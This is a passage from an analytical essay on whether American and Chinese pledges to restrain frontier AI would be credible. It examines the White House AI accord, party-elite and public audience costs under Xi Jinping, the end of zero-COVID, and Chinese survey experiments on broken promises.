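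A rival interested in frontier AI need not find this very alarming, because the AI Act's duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models follow a separate timetable and began in August 2025. But the same institutions could postpone or weaken those duties by the same procedure. The Act's limits are much harder to loosen when only one government wants to than when most governments and a majority in Parliament do.

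### What would break the White House accord?

The one-page accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 has no veto players. It calls for each company that trains and deploys frontier models to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

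The promises in the accord are made by companies. Trump signed it, but it commits his government to almost nothing. On legislation, the text says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law, so Washington would break no promise if it never did. The accord matters here because the administration is relying on the companies to restrain themselves where it might have regulated them.

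Having no outside auditor would be a clear breach, but other failures are arguable. If a company's model breaks into somebody's computers, the company has failed to "ensure" that its models do not hack, but it can reply that it promised only to have controls, and that it had them. The requirement for an independent auditor is weaker than it sounds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a company could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls. Desai runs a business that sells such audits, but the gap is plain from the accord's text.

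The people best placed to detect a breach work for the companies or are paid by them. The internal team and the auditor report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government what they find. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name an overseer. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, which would be by 1 February 2027.

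The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies and set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that day to review compliance. A journalist can now ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative, but it will be much harder to find out whether the audit was good.

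A company that misses the dates might still face some legal risk, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has with privacy policies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the new Force. But an FTC case would penalise the company, and would happen only if the administration chose to act. Antitrust law could even discourage compliance. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

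A rival has little reason to rely on the accord, though it can read it as a sign that American leaders, or at least their voters, are worried. Companies were already following several of the measures or had already promised to, so signing required them to change little, and a government that meant to race ahead on AI could have signed just as readily.

### When reporters expose a retreat

Reporting on chip exports shows how the press can expose lax AI policy, although such exports fall outside the definition of a restraint pledge. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On 7 November 2026 The New York Times reported that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

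In Lau and colleagues' account, the Commerce Department then issued a rule on 16 November against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Three days later Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman in the House, released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China, and six others. Leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

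The government thus changed its conduct within weeks, well before anyone could vote on it. Mast's role fits Slantchev's point about credibility. Voters may discount criticism from a party that wants the president's job, but Mast belonged to the president's party and published official records that anyone could check.

A broken restraint pledge would probably not draw the same response. The chip story came out during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia's chief executive, which would have drawn attention to almost any report about the company. More importantly, the administration was accused of helping China. If a newspaper revealed that it had secretly dropped limits on American AI, the accusation would be that it was trying too hard to stay ahead, and many of the same members of Congress might approve.

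## Party elites as an audience

A Chinese leader who dropped an AI pledge would have no opposition party to expose him and no free press to report it. Weeks argued in 2008 that such a leader may still face an audience cost, because senior officials can learn what he has done without press reports and can punish him for it. If so, the Communist Party could hold its leader to the pledge even if the public could not.

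### What officials need in order to punish a leader

Weeks's first condition is that officials can coordinate. An official who acts against the leader succeeds only if enough others do the same, and risks prison or worse by acting alone. Weeks compares this to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. Each official would join a plot if sure that the others would join too, but otherwise stays quiet.

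Suppose an official would gain 2 from a change of leader and lose 20 in a failed plot. Joining the plot makes sense only if it has at least a 91 per cent chance of success. If the official would lose only 2 in a failed plot, an even chance would be enough. A leader who commands the secret police can increase the losses from failure and can also stop officials from sounding each other out.

The officials who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they had the support of the KGB and majorities in the Presidium and the Central Committee. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts after he fell, which illustrates another part of the condition, that officials must be able to expect a career without the leader. A leader's relatives, and protégés with no following of their own, may prefer keeping a bad leader to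 risking their own posts by removing him.

Audience costs also require officials to disapprove of the breach itself. Weeks thought they would if it damaged the country's credibility or made the leader look incompetent. She saw no reason for officials to care less than voters about either, but she did not test this, and she wrote that the interests of elite audiences were poorly understood. The assumption is more doubtful for a restraint pledge than for a threat, since officials might see a leader who abandoned AI limits to keep up with the United States as competent.

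Finally, foreigners must be able to see that officials have a real chance of removing the leader, though they don't need to know what each official thinks. British newspapers reported on Khrushchev's troubles at home after he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, two years before he lost office.

Weeks expected stable single-party regimes to meet these conditions. Their officials rise through the party, do not owe their posts to one person and can expect to survive a change of leader. Under personalist rule, the leader controls appointments and the security services, so officials cannot easily remove him. Her example is Kim Il Sung of North Korea, who once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

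### How other states responded to autocrats' threats

To test this, Weeks used a record of military threats and uses of force between states, mainly from 1946 to 1999. She took most of her regime types from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who had classified dictatorships by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security apparatus. The outcome was whether the target responded with military action, which should be less likely if the threat is credible.

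When Weeks grouped all autocracies together, she found, as earlier studies had, that targets resisted democracies less often than autocracies. Most of this democratic advantage disappeared when she separated autocracies by type. The table gives her estimates for a dispute over policy, with factors such as relative power and distance held at typical values.

| State that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target responded militarily |
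|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The results held when she left out China, the Soviet Union and other states with many disputes. The autocracies' general democracy scores did not explain the differences between them. But the estimates were imprecise, and only personalist regimes and unstable autocracies differed clearly from stable democracies. The matching figures for democracies and single-party regimes are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

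Weeks also never observed anyone punishing a leader. She inferred the penalty from how other states reacted, but they might have resisted personalist rulers for other reasons, such as a belief that those rulers' armies were weak. She thought that explanation unlikely. She did not test promises either, although she pointed out that a leader could also be punished at home for breaking a commitment not to invade a neighbour.

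### Does the democratic advantage survive?

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, went further than Weeks and questioned the data behind the democratic advantage. They found that the data sets most often used to show it contained few threats of any kind and few successful ones by democracies. A record of military disputes can include a state that moved troops or seized a fishing boat without demanding anything, and if the other side did nothing, it had not necessarily given in. When they counted only explicit demands backed by a threat of force, they found that democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

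This supports Weeks's conclusion but weakens her evidence, because she used the same outcome as the studies that Downes and Sechser criticised. Random errors in that outcome would tend to hide differences between regimes. They could explain why single-party states looked like democracies, but would not easily explain why personalist regimes looked worse. A more systematic error might explain that, for instance if personalist rulers started disputes that left the target little choice but to respond.

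Two later studies tried to estimate audience costs directly while accounting for leaders' efforts to avoid them. In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015), Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang found that leaders of all kinds face audience costs but that democratic leaders face larger ones. They assumed that the cost changes linearly with a country's democracy score, so their method cannot show whether a party that can remove its leader imposes higher costs than an equally undemocratic party that cannot. Their data also came from the years between the world wars.

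In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimated a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries, using monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007. Democracies tended to have higher costs, but those with an international rival had costs roughly similar to those of autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, such as China. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more leeway in dealing with a rival.

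By these estimates, Washington would have little advantage over Beijing, because an American AI pledge would be directed largely at a rival. But the estimates are a poor guide to China now, because they end five years before Xi came to power. Chinese law still lets the national legislature remove the president, so a researcher who checked only for that provision would see no change. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also counted a cost whenever a country de-escalated a dispute before its opponent did, whether or not its leader had promised anything, so their estimates are not a close measure of the penalty for breaking a promise.

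Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders offered a way to reconcile these findings in a 2020 article. They argue that every government has a default level of domestic constraint, set by its institutions and usually higher in a democracy. Leaders can raise or lower constraint from that level. An autocrat can let an audience form, and a democratic leader can avoid scrutiny by acting in secret, so the two may face similar constraints in a particular dispute. Regime type still matters because these moves are not equally easy or risky for both.

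This is a serious problem for a Chinese restraint pledge. Xi could give officials a reason to defend a limit on AI, for example by having a Party congress endorse it and putting a senior colleague in charge. But a rival would have to consider whether he could later dismiss the colleague and have the Party reinterpret the text. If he could do so whenever he liked, these measures would do little to hold him to the pledge.

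### How a ruling party can bind its leader

Authoritarian rulers seem to have more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002. Because the estimate covers only rulers who lost office this way, it does not show how often rulers fall.

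In Svolik's model of power-sharing, a ruler governs with allies and is tempted to take more power at their expense. The allies can threaten to overthrow him, but they cannot see everything he does and may not notice in time that he is becoming too strong. Rules on regular meetings, fixed terms and promotion help because everybody can see when he breaks them. These rules work only while the allies could still overthrow him. Each time he gains power unopposed, their threat weakens, until he can ignore the rules.

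Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer explained why a ruler might want a party that could resist him. If he promises not to seize his supporters' wealth, but each supporter knows only about his own treatment, the ruler can rob them one at a time. A party lets supporters learn how he treats the others and respond together. This gives them more reason to trust him and invest, which makes him richer, but it also makes it easier for them to organise against him.

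In their model, the people who enforce a leader's promise are the ones who lose if he breaks it. Most Party members would lose nothing immediately if Xi dropped a limit on training AI models. A party may therefore protect its members' property quite reliably and still do nothing about a broken promise to Washington.

Even officials who wanted to act might leave it to others. They would benefit from a new leader whether or not they had joined the plot, but only the plotters would risk prison. In the example above, suppose one official's participation raises the plot's chance of success from 94 to 95 per cent. By joining, the official gains an average of 0.02 (1 per cent of 2) but takes on a 5 per cent chance of losing 20, an average loss of 1. The official stays out, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way. The problem is worse in a large elite, where each person makes less difference.

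In Weeks's version of the game, those who join also gain influence under the new leader, which is a partial answer. If the gain of 2 went only to participants, it would be worth 1.9 at those odds, and joining would make sense again. A small group at the top can also act for the rest. But few officials would take such a risk over an AI pledge alone. A breach would more plausibly add to other grievances, just as the retreat from Cuba was one of many complaints against Khrushchev.

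### How Xi has weakened his audience

China's presidential term limit is the clearest example of a rule that almost nobody defended. In March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit from the constitution. The legal change was modest, because Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the Party and of its Central Military Commission, had no such limit. The vote was more important for showing officials that almost none of their colleagues would publicly oppose him.

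The Party also ended a practice that had let senior officials learn each other's views. Before the congresses of 2007 and 2012, it polled several hundred of them on candidates for the Politburo. In 2017 it replaced the poll with individual interviews, some of which Xi conducted himself. Officials could still give their opinions to Xi or his staff, but they no longer learned how many others agreed.

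Purges have since thinned the Central Committee, the body that formally elects the Party's leader. Of the 376 full and alternate members chosen in 2022, 364 attended the July 2024 meeting, where the committee called for a system of AI safety oversight. Attendance fell to 315 in October 2025, according to Mint's *Unusual absences and record punishments rock China Communist Party’s top meeting*. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* reports that it fell to 279 in October 2026, when the committee confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 officials. Chen Gang, of the National University of Singapore, estimates that the Party has now expelled about a fifth of the full members. He told The Straits Times, for *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, that they had already survived ten years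 of Xi's campaign against corruption.

The armed forces have lost even more of their leaders. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and eight other senior officers. Business Standard's *China's Communist Party reshuffles elite ranks amid sweeping military purge* (2025) describes He's removal as the first of a serving general at that level since the Cultural Revolution. A year later only two of the commission's seven members were left, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who is known for investigating corruption in the army rather than commanding troops.

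A researcher answering Geddes's questions about China today would probably say that the leader controls the security apparatus and that high office depends on his favour. Some answers would still fit single-party rule, since Xi has not filled the top posts with relatives and the Party still has committees at every level. But Weeks placed hybrids with a personalist element in the personalist group, and China now seems to belong there. If her estimates for threats also applied to AI pledges, China would have moved from the same group as stable democracies to the group whose threats foreigners resisted most.

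### The case that the Party still constrains him

Some analysts have read the same events as signs of a struggle that Xi might lose. After the October 2025 meeting, Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* quoted Cercius, a Canadian consultancy with contrarian views. Cercius saw Zhang Shengmin's promotion as a compromise between Xi and General Zhang Youxia, and one of its analysts thought it unclear which of the two was stronger in the military. The Party has since expelled Zhang Youxia, so Xi won the contest if there was one.

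A better argument is that a leader who felt secure would not need to keep removing people he had promoted. In Svolik's model, officials act against a ruler when he takes too much, and those who expect to be removed next have less to lose by acting. But Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Mint that Xi was purging faster because he was "firmly in control of elite politics" and appeared unconcerned about damage to his reputation. Both could be right, since Xi may fear plots and be very good at preventing them. Foreigners see only his successes, though, so they have no evidence of officials who could make him keep a promise.

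Autocracies also often contain factions that cannot defeat one another, as Egorov and Sonin note. China probably still has rival networks in its ministries and provinces, and Xi needs them to carry out his decisions. El País' *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China* describes his persistent difficulty in turning concentrated authority into effective policy across the country. Officials can frustrate a leader by carrying out orders slowly, but this does little to make an AI pledge credible. They might ignore a limit that Beijing sincerely wanted to keep, and would have less reason to obstruct an order to race ahead.

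The next Party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, and most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term. A congress chooses a new Central Committee, which then elects the Politburo, so officials should have the most influence over their leader at that time. But if Xi controls the list of candidates, anyone hoping for promotion has good reason not to criticise him beforehand. After the 2027 congress, he would not face another until 2032.

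Long personal rule helps a rival state in one way, because the leader who makes a pledge is likely to be the one who has to keep it. Beijing must allow for an American presidential election in 2028, whereas Washington can plan for Xi to remain. But he will be 74 by the 2027 party congress and has no obvious successor, so a pledge that depended on his own views could end suddenly if he died or fell ill.

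### The end of zero-COVID

The best recent test of whether elites punish Xi for a reversal is his decision to give up zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. In May 2022 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, told officials to fight any words or deeds that questioned the policy. Xi praised it in his report to the Party congress that October.

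On 11 November the government relaxed some of the rules. On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue. Protests followed in several cities, and some demonstrators in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. The government dropped most of the controls on 7 December, less than seven weeks after the congress closed.

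The disease then spread through a population in which many older people were not fully vaccinated. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated that 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died in December and January than normal (uncertainty range about 0.7 to 4.4 million). China had reported about 60,000 COVID-related deaths in hospitals by 12 January.

Xi lost no visible support among the elite. In March 2023 the legislature gave him a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. Li Qiang, who had been Shanghai's Party secretary during its harsh lockdown in the spring of 2022, became premier. The Standing Committee had declared a "decisive victory" over the epidemic in February. Officials explained that the virus had become less dangerous and that the controls had gained time, so they could present the change as a success. The same kind of excuse, an appeal to new information, reduced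 penalties in the experiments on American voters, but in China the government also controlled the press that might have disputed it.

The audience cost may still have been above zero. Many people wanted the controls to end, and local officials who were running out of money to pay for them probably did too. They could have disliked Xi's inconsistency but liked the new policy more than enough to make up for it. The case fits an A of 0 in the illustrative model, but it also fits an A of 5 outweighed by a G of 10. Officials may also have been angry in private. But the reversal is strong evidence against the idea that a policy becomes too politically damaging to abandon once Xi has tied his authority to it.

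Xi kept the zero-Covid policy for most of 2022, even though it badly damaged the economy, which grew by 3 per cent that year against a target of about 5.5 per cent. His public commitment may have stopped him from dropping the policy sooner, but so may fear of mass deaths or a wish to avoid upheaval before the party congress. If the congress was the reason, party elites had some influence over when the policy ended. In that case, a leader might be least likely to break an AI pledge in the months before a congress and most likely to break it just after one.

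Some of the differences between an AI pledge and zero-COVID would favour the pledge. By late 2022 the controls were failing to contain the virus, so Xi may have had no tolerable way to keep his commitment. A government can keep a limit on large training runs by refusing to allow them. Zero-COVID also disrupted the lives of hundreds of millions of people who could protest against it, while few people would notice an AI limit. And a foreign government that had slowed its own AI programme in return would have a reason to complain if the pledge were broken.

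Everyone in China knew within days that the controls had gone, but only a few officials might learn of a secret training run. Weeks thought it would be hard to hide a broken threat from regime insiders even without a free press, but that is less certain for work in a closed laboratory, particularly if insiders are afraid to ask questions. Powerful people, including company executives, generals and local leaders who want growth, would also push to break an AI pledge.

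### Who in the Party would object to racing?

The security services have the most obvious interest in limiting AI. A model that helped dissidents organise, attacked Chinese networks or escaped its operators' control would threaten the Party they protect. But they also want powerful models for surveillance and espionage. They could support developing a system while strictly controlling who uses it, and then they would not object if a promise to delay it were abandoned. Above all, they answer to Xi, and Weeks treated a leader's control of the security services as a reason to doubt that elites could punish that leader.

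Officials who censor the internet are concerned more narrowly with models that produce forbidden political content, which a company can fix without making a model any less capable of designing a weapon. Diplomats might care about a promise to a foreign government because they have to make the next one, but their position is currently weak. Liu Jianchao, who once headed the Party's international department, and Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister, were among the 33 people whose expulsion the Central Committee confirmed in October. The Straits Times does not link either case to AI, but the expulsions give other officials in such jobs a reason to be careful.

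Scientists are the group most likely to object because of the danger itself. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has joined Western researchers in calling for limits on dangerous AI. Scientists like him can reach senior leaders and may influence those leaders' beliefs. But they cannot remove a leader who ignores them, and they have no seats on the bodies with the formal power to do so.

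If none of these groups can punish Xi, his restraint depends largely on how dangerous he thinks AI is, which in turn depends on what officials tell him. Egorov and Sonin describe how dictators tend to end up poorly informed and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. Someone who learned that a laboratory had lost control of a model might hesitate to report it if the project had Xi's support. A warning that reached him could still persuade him to stop, but it would do so by lowering G, the gain he expects from racing, and would work just as well if China had never made a pledge.

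## The Chinese public as an audience

Even if Party officials cannot punish Xi for dropping an AI pledge, ordinary citizens might. They cannot vote him out, but he gave up zero-COVID within two weeks of the first street protests against it, and the Party works hard to find out what people think. Survey researchers have gathered plenty of evidence on whether Chinese citizens dislike broken commitments, but very little on whether the leadership has reason to fear those citizens.

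### Broken threats and a broken promise

Li and Chen (2021) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three rounds for *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*. The first two rounds, in February and October 2014, repeated Tomz's American experiment on empty threats with China in place of the United States. The third, in May 2015, used a scenario in which the Chinese government broke a promise to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission. The figures in the table come from the article's 2018 preprint. Each shows how much higher disapproval was than for a government that stayed out without making a threat or promise.

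| What the government did before letting the matter drop | China | United States (Tomz) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Made a show of force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without losing any troops | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost troops | 13 points | 32 points |
| Promised peacekeepers and never sent them | 7.3 points | Not tested |
| Sent peacekeepers and withdrew them early | 10 points | Not tested |

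Chinese respondents punished an empty threat nearly as much as Americans did, but their disapproval did not grow steadily as the government became more deeply involved. Li and Chen suspect that people gave the government some credit for showing strength. The result for verbal threats was also unstable, at 5.6 points in February and 14 in October, and the February figure could be due to chance.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and one reminding people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of "bluster", meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. If the same is true of promises, a Chinese government could win approval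 by talking about safe AI in general terms, without risking much if it did nothing.

The peacekeeping experiment is a better guide to restraint pledges than the experiments on threats, because respondents could not object that the government had been belligerent. It also makes the right comparison, between a government that broke a promise and one that acted the same way after promising nothing. However, only a quarter of respondents disapproved when the government broke its word, compared with about 16 per cent when it had promised nothing. All respondents had also read that the mission failed and the humanitarian crisis got worse, which may have made them less forgiving.

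The broken promise was a promise to act, whereas a government that drops an AI pledge breaks a promise of restraint, which is called backing in. Han and Fu designed an experiment to test this on Chinese respondents, using eight versions of a territorial dispute. In some versions, the government promises restraint and then escalates, and it may justify this by blaming foreign entanglement or a betrayal of trust. Their 2025 conference abstract gives hypotheses but no results. If Chinese respondents, like the Americans Levy and colleagues surveyed, minded backing in about half as much as an empty threat, the penalty would be around 6 points. The later American replication found no penalty.

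### Whose reputation?

Li and Chen asked people who disapproved of breaking the peacekeeping promise to explain why. Of the 256 who gave a usable answer, 62 per cent said it would damage China's reputation and credibility abroad. Others thought the mission's failure would hurt Chinese interests, or that China had a duty to help. When Li and Chen asked all respondents whether countries must keep their promises, 78 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said it depended on the situation and 5 per cent put national interests first.

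This is fairly encouraging for a pledge made to a foreign government, since many Chinese citizens seem to care whether foreigners can trust their country. But people who care about reputation have less reason to object if they believe the other side cheated first, so Han and Fu's "betrayal of trust" is an important excuse to test. Beijing could say American companies had never really slowed down, and few Chinese citizens could check whether that was true.

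### A crowd that wants restraint

A rival might learn more from the protests the Chinese government allows than from surveys of Chinese opinion. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, explains how protest can make an autocrat's position believable. Protests can turn against the government and become harder to stop as they grow, so a government that allows an anti-foreign protest accepts a risk that a less determined one would avoid. Allowing the protest also makes it riskier to concede, because the crowd may turn on leaders who give in. A foreign government that sees this has more reason to compromise.

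Weiss studied two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the government kept protesters off the streets. Weiss found that China's handling of protest affected what American officials believed about its resolve.

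The 2001 case is more useful for AI, since Beijing would want to look cooperative. Suppose it signed an agreement to limit large training runs and then broke up nationalist protests against it. This would show that it was willing to anger people for the sake of the agreement, but it would be a sunk cost and would not hold the government to its word afterwards. The people it had angered would welcome a later decision to break the agreement. Nationalist protest can make it harder for a government to back down from a tough position, but a government taking a conciliatory position can only use protest to show good faith, by suppressing it.

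To use public pressure to bind itself to AI restraint, Beijing would need to tolerate protests by people who wanted restraint. Chinese citizens have sometimes protested against local dangers. In 2007 thousands of people marched in Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities eventually moved it to Zhangzhou, in the same province. A large training run doesn't obviously threaten people who live nearby. People might protest against a data centre, but, as in America, moving it would probably satisfy them.

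Nationalists would be more likely to want China to race. The Washington Free Beacon's *China's Growing Hawkishness* quotes a later article in which Weiss examined five surveys and described Chinese attitudes as "generally hawkish". Majorities wanted China to rely more on military strength, spend more on defence and send troops to retake disputed islands. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* cites a Tsinghua University survey from April 2024 in which 81 per cent of respondents viewed the American government unfavourably.

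The Chinese public might still support limits on AI, since someone can want a stronger navy and also fear AI that nobody controls. The Chicago Council also notes that Chinese views of the United States seem to respond to events, so a period of cooperation might soften them. But if a Chinese leader broke an AI pledge, the people most likely to protest over relations with America would probably support him.

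### How the government can change the audience's mind

When the Chinese government breaks a promise, it can try to persuade the public that doing so was right, and it can also decide how the evening news covers it. An American president has to rely on persuasion, usually against an opposition that says breaking the promise was wrong.

In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu chose two subjects on which Beijing had substantially changed its position: state-owned companies and the South China Sea dispute with the Philippines. In July 2016 state television dismissed an international ruling on the dispute as "completely invalid". A year later it reported that the foreign ministry supported a settlement that would benefit both countries.

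The researchers showed 830 people news segments that presented these subjects in different ways. One segment on the Philippines called sovereignty "sacred and inviolable", while another described growing trade and said the two countries' common interests far outweighed their differences. Both began with the same background information. Respondents moved towards whichever position their segment supported, regardless of their earlier political leanings. The effect was still present in a second survey, which 354 of them took up to 48 hours later.

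The experiment suggests that state television can win support for either side of a question. The government could try to build support for an AI pledge by broadcasting reports about models escaping from their operators, and later justify dropping it with reports about American breakthroughs. But the experiment does not show that people forgive a reversal, because no respondent watched a hawkish segment and then a friendly one. The respondents had also agreed to take part, while people at home can ignore the news.

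Other experiments tested ways to justify backing down. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) used a hypothetical conflict with Japan in a 2015 survey. People were more willing to accept a concession if the leader turned to economic sanctions instead of force, spoke of China's peaceful identity, mentioned the harm conflict would do to development, or accepted United Nations mediation. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval also rose if the government justified restraint now by promising success later, or recalled past injustices by foreign powers.

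These justifications would help Beijing make an AI pledge as well as escape one. A leader could present a limit on AI as the act of a peaceful and responsible power, or as a pause that would leave China stronger. He would have more trouble if the limit looked like a surrender. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, approval fell below its starting level, particularly among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down under American military threats. If Washington visibly extracted a pledge, perhaps by threatening tighter controls on chips, the pledge might be unpopular from the start, and breaking it could gain Xi support.

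Quek has also studied whether the government can calm anti-foreign feeling. According to a summary of his research on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, he and Samuel Chan found in 2024 that official persuasion made Chinese citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when it did not change how they felt. Persuasion worked less well on highly patriotic people. In a separate experiment during the trade war, Quek and John Koo found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of de-escalation by describing the outcome as a win, but that the message could lose its effect if Washington claimed a win in the same words.

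The government can also limit public discussion of a subject. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* (2023) compares the Party's management of opinion to a dam with hundreds of gates, which propaganda officials open or close by adjusting official statements and censorship. In a 2017 border dispute with India, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements in 72 days and warned that the public was losing patience. After deadly clashes on the same border in 2020, it tried to limit what people knew and did not name its four dead until eight months later.

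A Chinese government that sincerely wanted the public to hold it to an AI pledge could publicise the limit and encourage people to care about it. But a rival would know that the same officials could later tell people the limit was out of date.

### How far to trust the answers

*What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters* (Truex, 2025) reviews whether the people who answer Chinese surveys represent the population and whether they answer honestly. Researchers have increasingly replaced face-to-face surveys of random samples with online panels that people choose to join, usually for money. Panel members tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and some rush through the questions. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

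Li and Chen recruited all their respondents from an online panel, which may bias their results in either direction. In the experiments on threats, the average audience cost was 14 points among people aged 30 and over but only 5 among younger people, so a panel with too many young members would understate the cost. It was 10 points among graduates and 4 among everyone else, so a panel with too many graduates would overstate it. Most Chinese adults have no degree, but the estimate of 4 points for this group is very imprecise because only 57 respondents without a degree read about the government that stayed out.

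Fear may also distort the answers. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that about 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing in surveys what they think of the regime. Others may give the safe answer rather than their real view. Researchers can detect this with a list experiment, in which they ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the respondents get an extra, sensitive statement, such as one supporting Xi. If that half agrees with 2.48 statements on average and the other half with 1.80, about 68 per cent of people support him. One such study estimated his support at 65 to 70 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent when researchers asked directly. Other studies have found a much smaller gap, or none.

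Exaggerated support for the government does limited damage to estimates of audience costs, because the researcher compares two groups that both exaggerate. Suppose a quarter of the people who disapproved in each group said they did not. A true penalty of 16 percentage points would then appear as 12, but no penalty would appear where none existed. The survey would understate the penalty further if people became more cautious after reading that their government had broken its word.

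Truex also quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who warns that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the correct answer. This could push the results the other way, because someone who reads that a government promised peacekeepers and never sent them may decide that the correct answer is to disapprove, and may write "countries must keep their promises" for the same reason. On balance, the surveys are good enough to show that some Chinese citizens dislike broken commitments, but a rival should not read much into the exact number of points.

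### What people think of AI, and what they have been promised

The Chinese public seems much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, which Stanford University's AI Index reproduced in 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of American respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

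That question is a poor guide to whether people want limits on dangerous AI. Someone who likes translation software might still want the government to forbid a model that could help make a biological weapon. A more useful question would describe such a model and ask whether China should delay it even if the United States did not. Respondents might find this question easier to answer honestly than questions about Xi, at least until the government took a clear position. After that, support for the limit might only reflect support for the Party's current line.

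The promises made to the public are vague. The Party's published decision of July 2024 calls for AI safety oversight, and the Party said it would complete the decision's reforms by 2029. But the decision does not say which models the oversight should cover or what it should forbid, so almost any new agency or rule could count. The interim measures of 2023 are more specific, but they cover services offered to the public, not models that a company trains without offering them to anyone.

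Neither document sets a limit that citizens could see the government cross. If China never restricted its most powerful models, a well-informed person might be disappointed but would struggle to name the promise it had broken. The peacekeeping respondents could name the broken promise because they were told exactly what the government had promised and that it had not done it.

### Can disapproval reach the leadership?

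In the third round of their survey, Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. The largest group, 40 per cent, said they would do nothing, and one of them remarked that the opinions of ordinary people did not count. Another 15 per cent said they had no complaints. The rest said they would talk to friends, complain on social media, contact the government or protest.

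People who had disapproved of the government in the peacekeeping scenario were more willing to act, but only 14 per cent of them said they would complain to the government and 4 per cent said they would protest. The Chinese phrase for protest quoted in the preprint can mean lodging an objection rather than marching. The broken promise raised disapproval by 8.7 percentage points on average. If 14 per cent of those extra critics complained and 4 per cent protested, fewer than 2 adults in 100 would act because of the broken promise. The true share would probably be even smaller, because people can tell a survey they would protest without having to do it.

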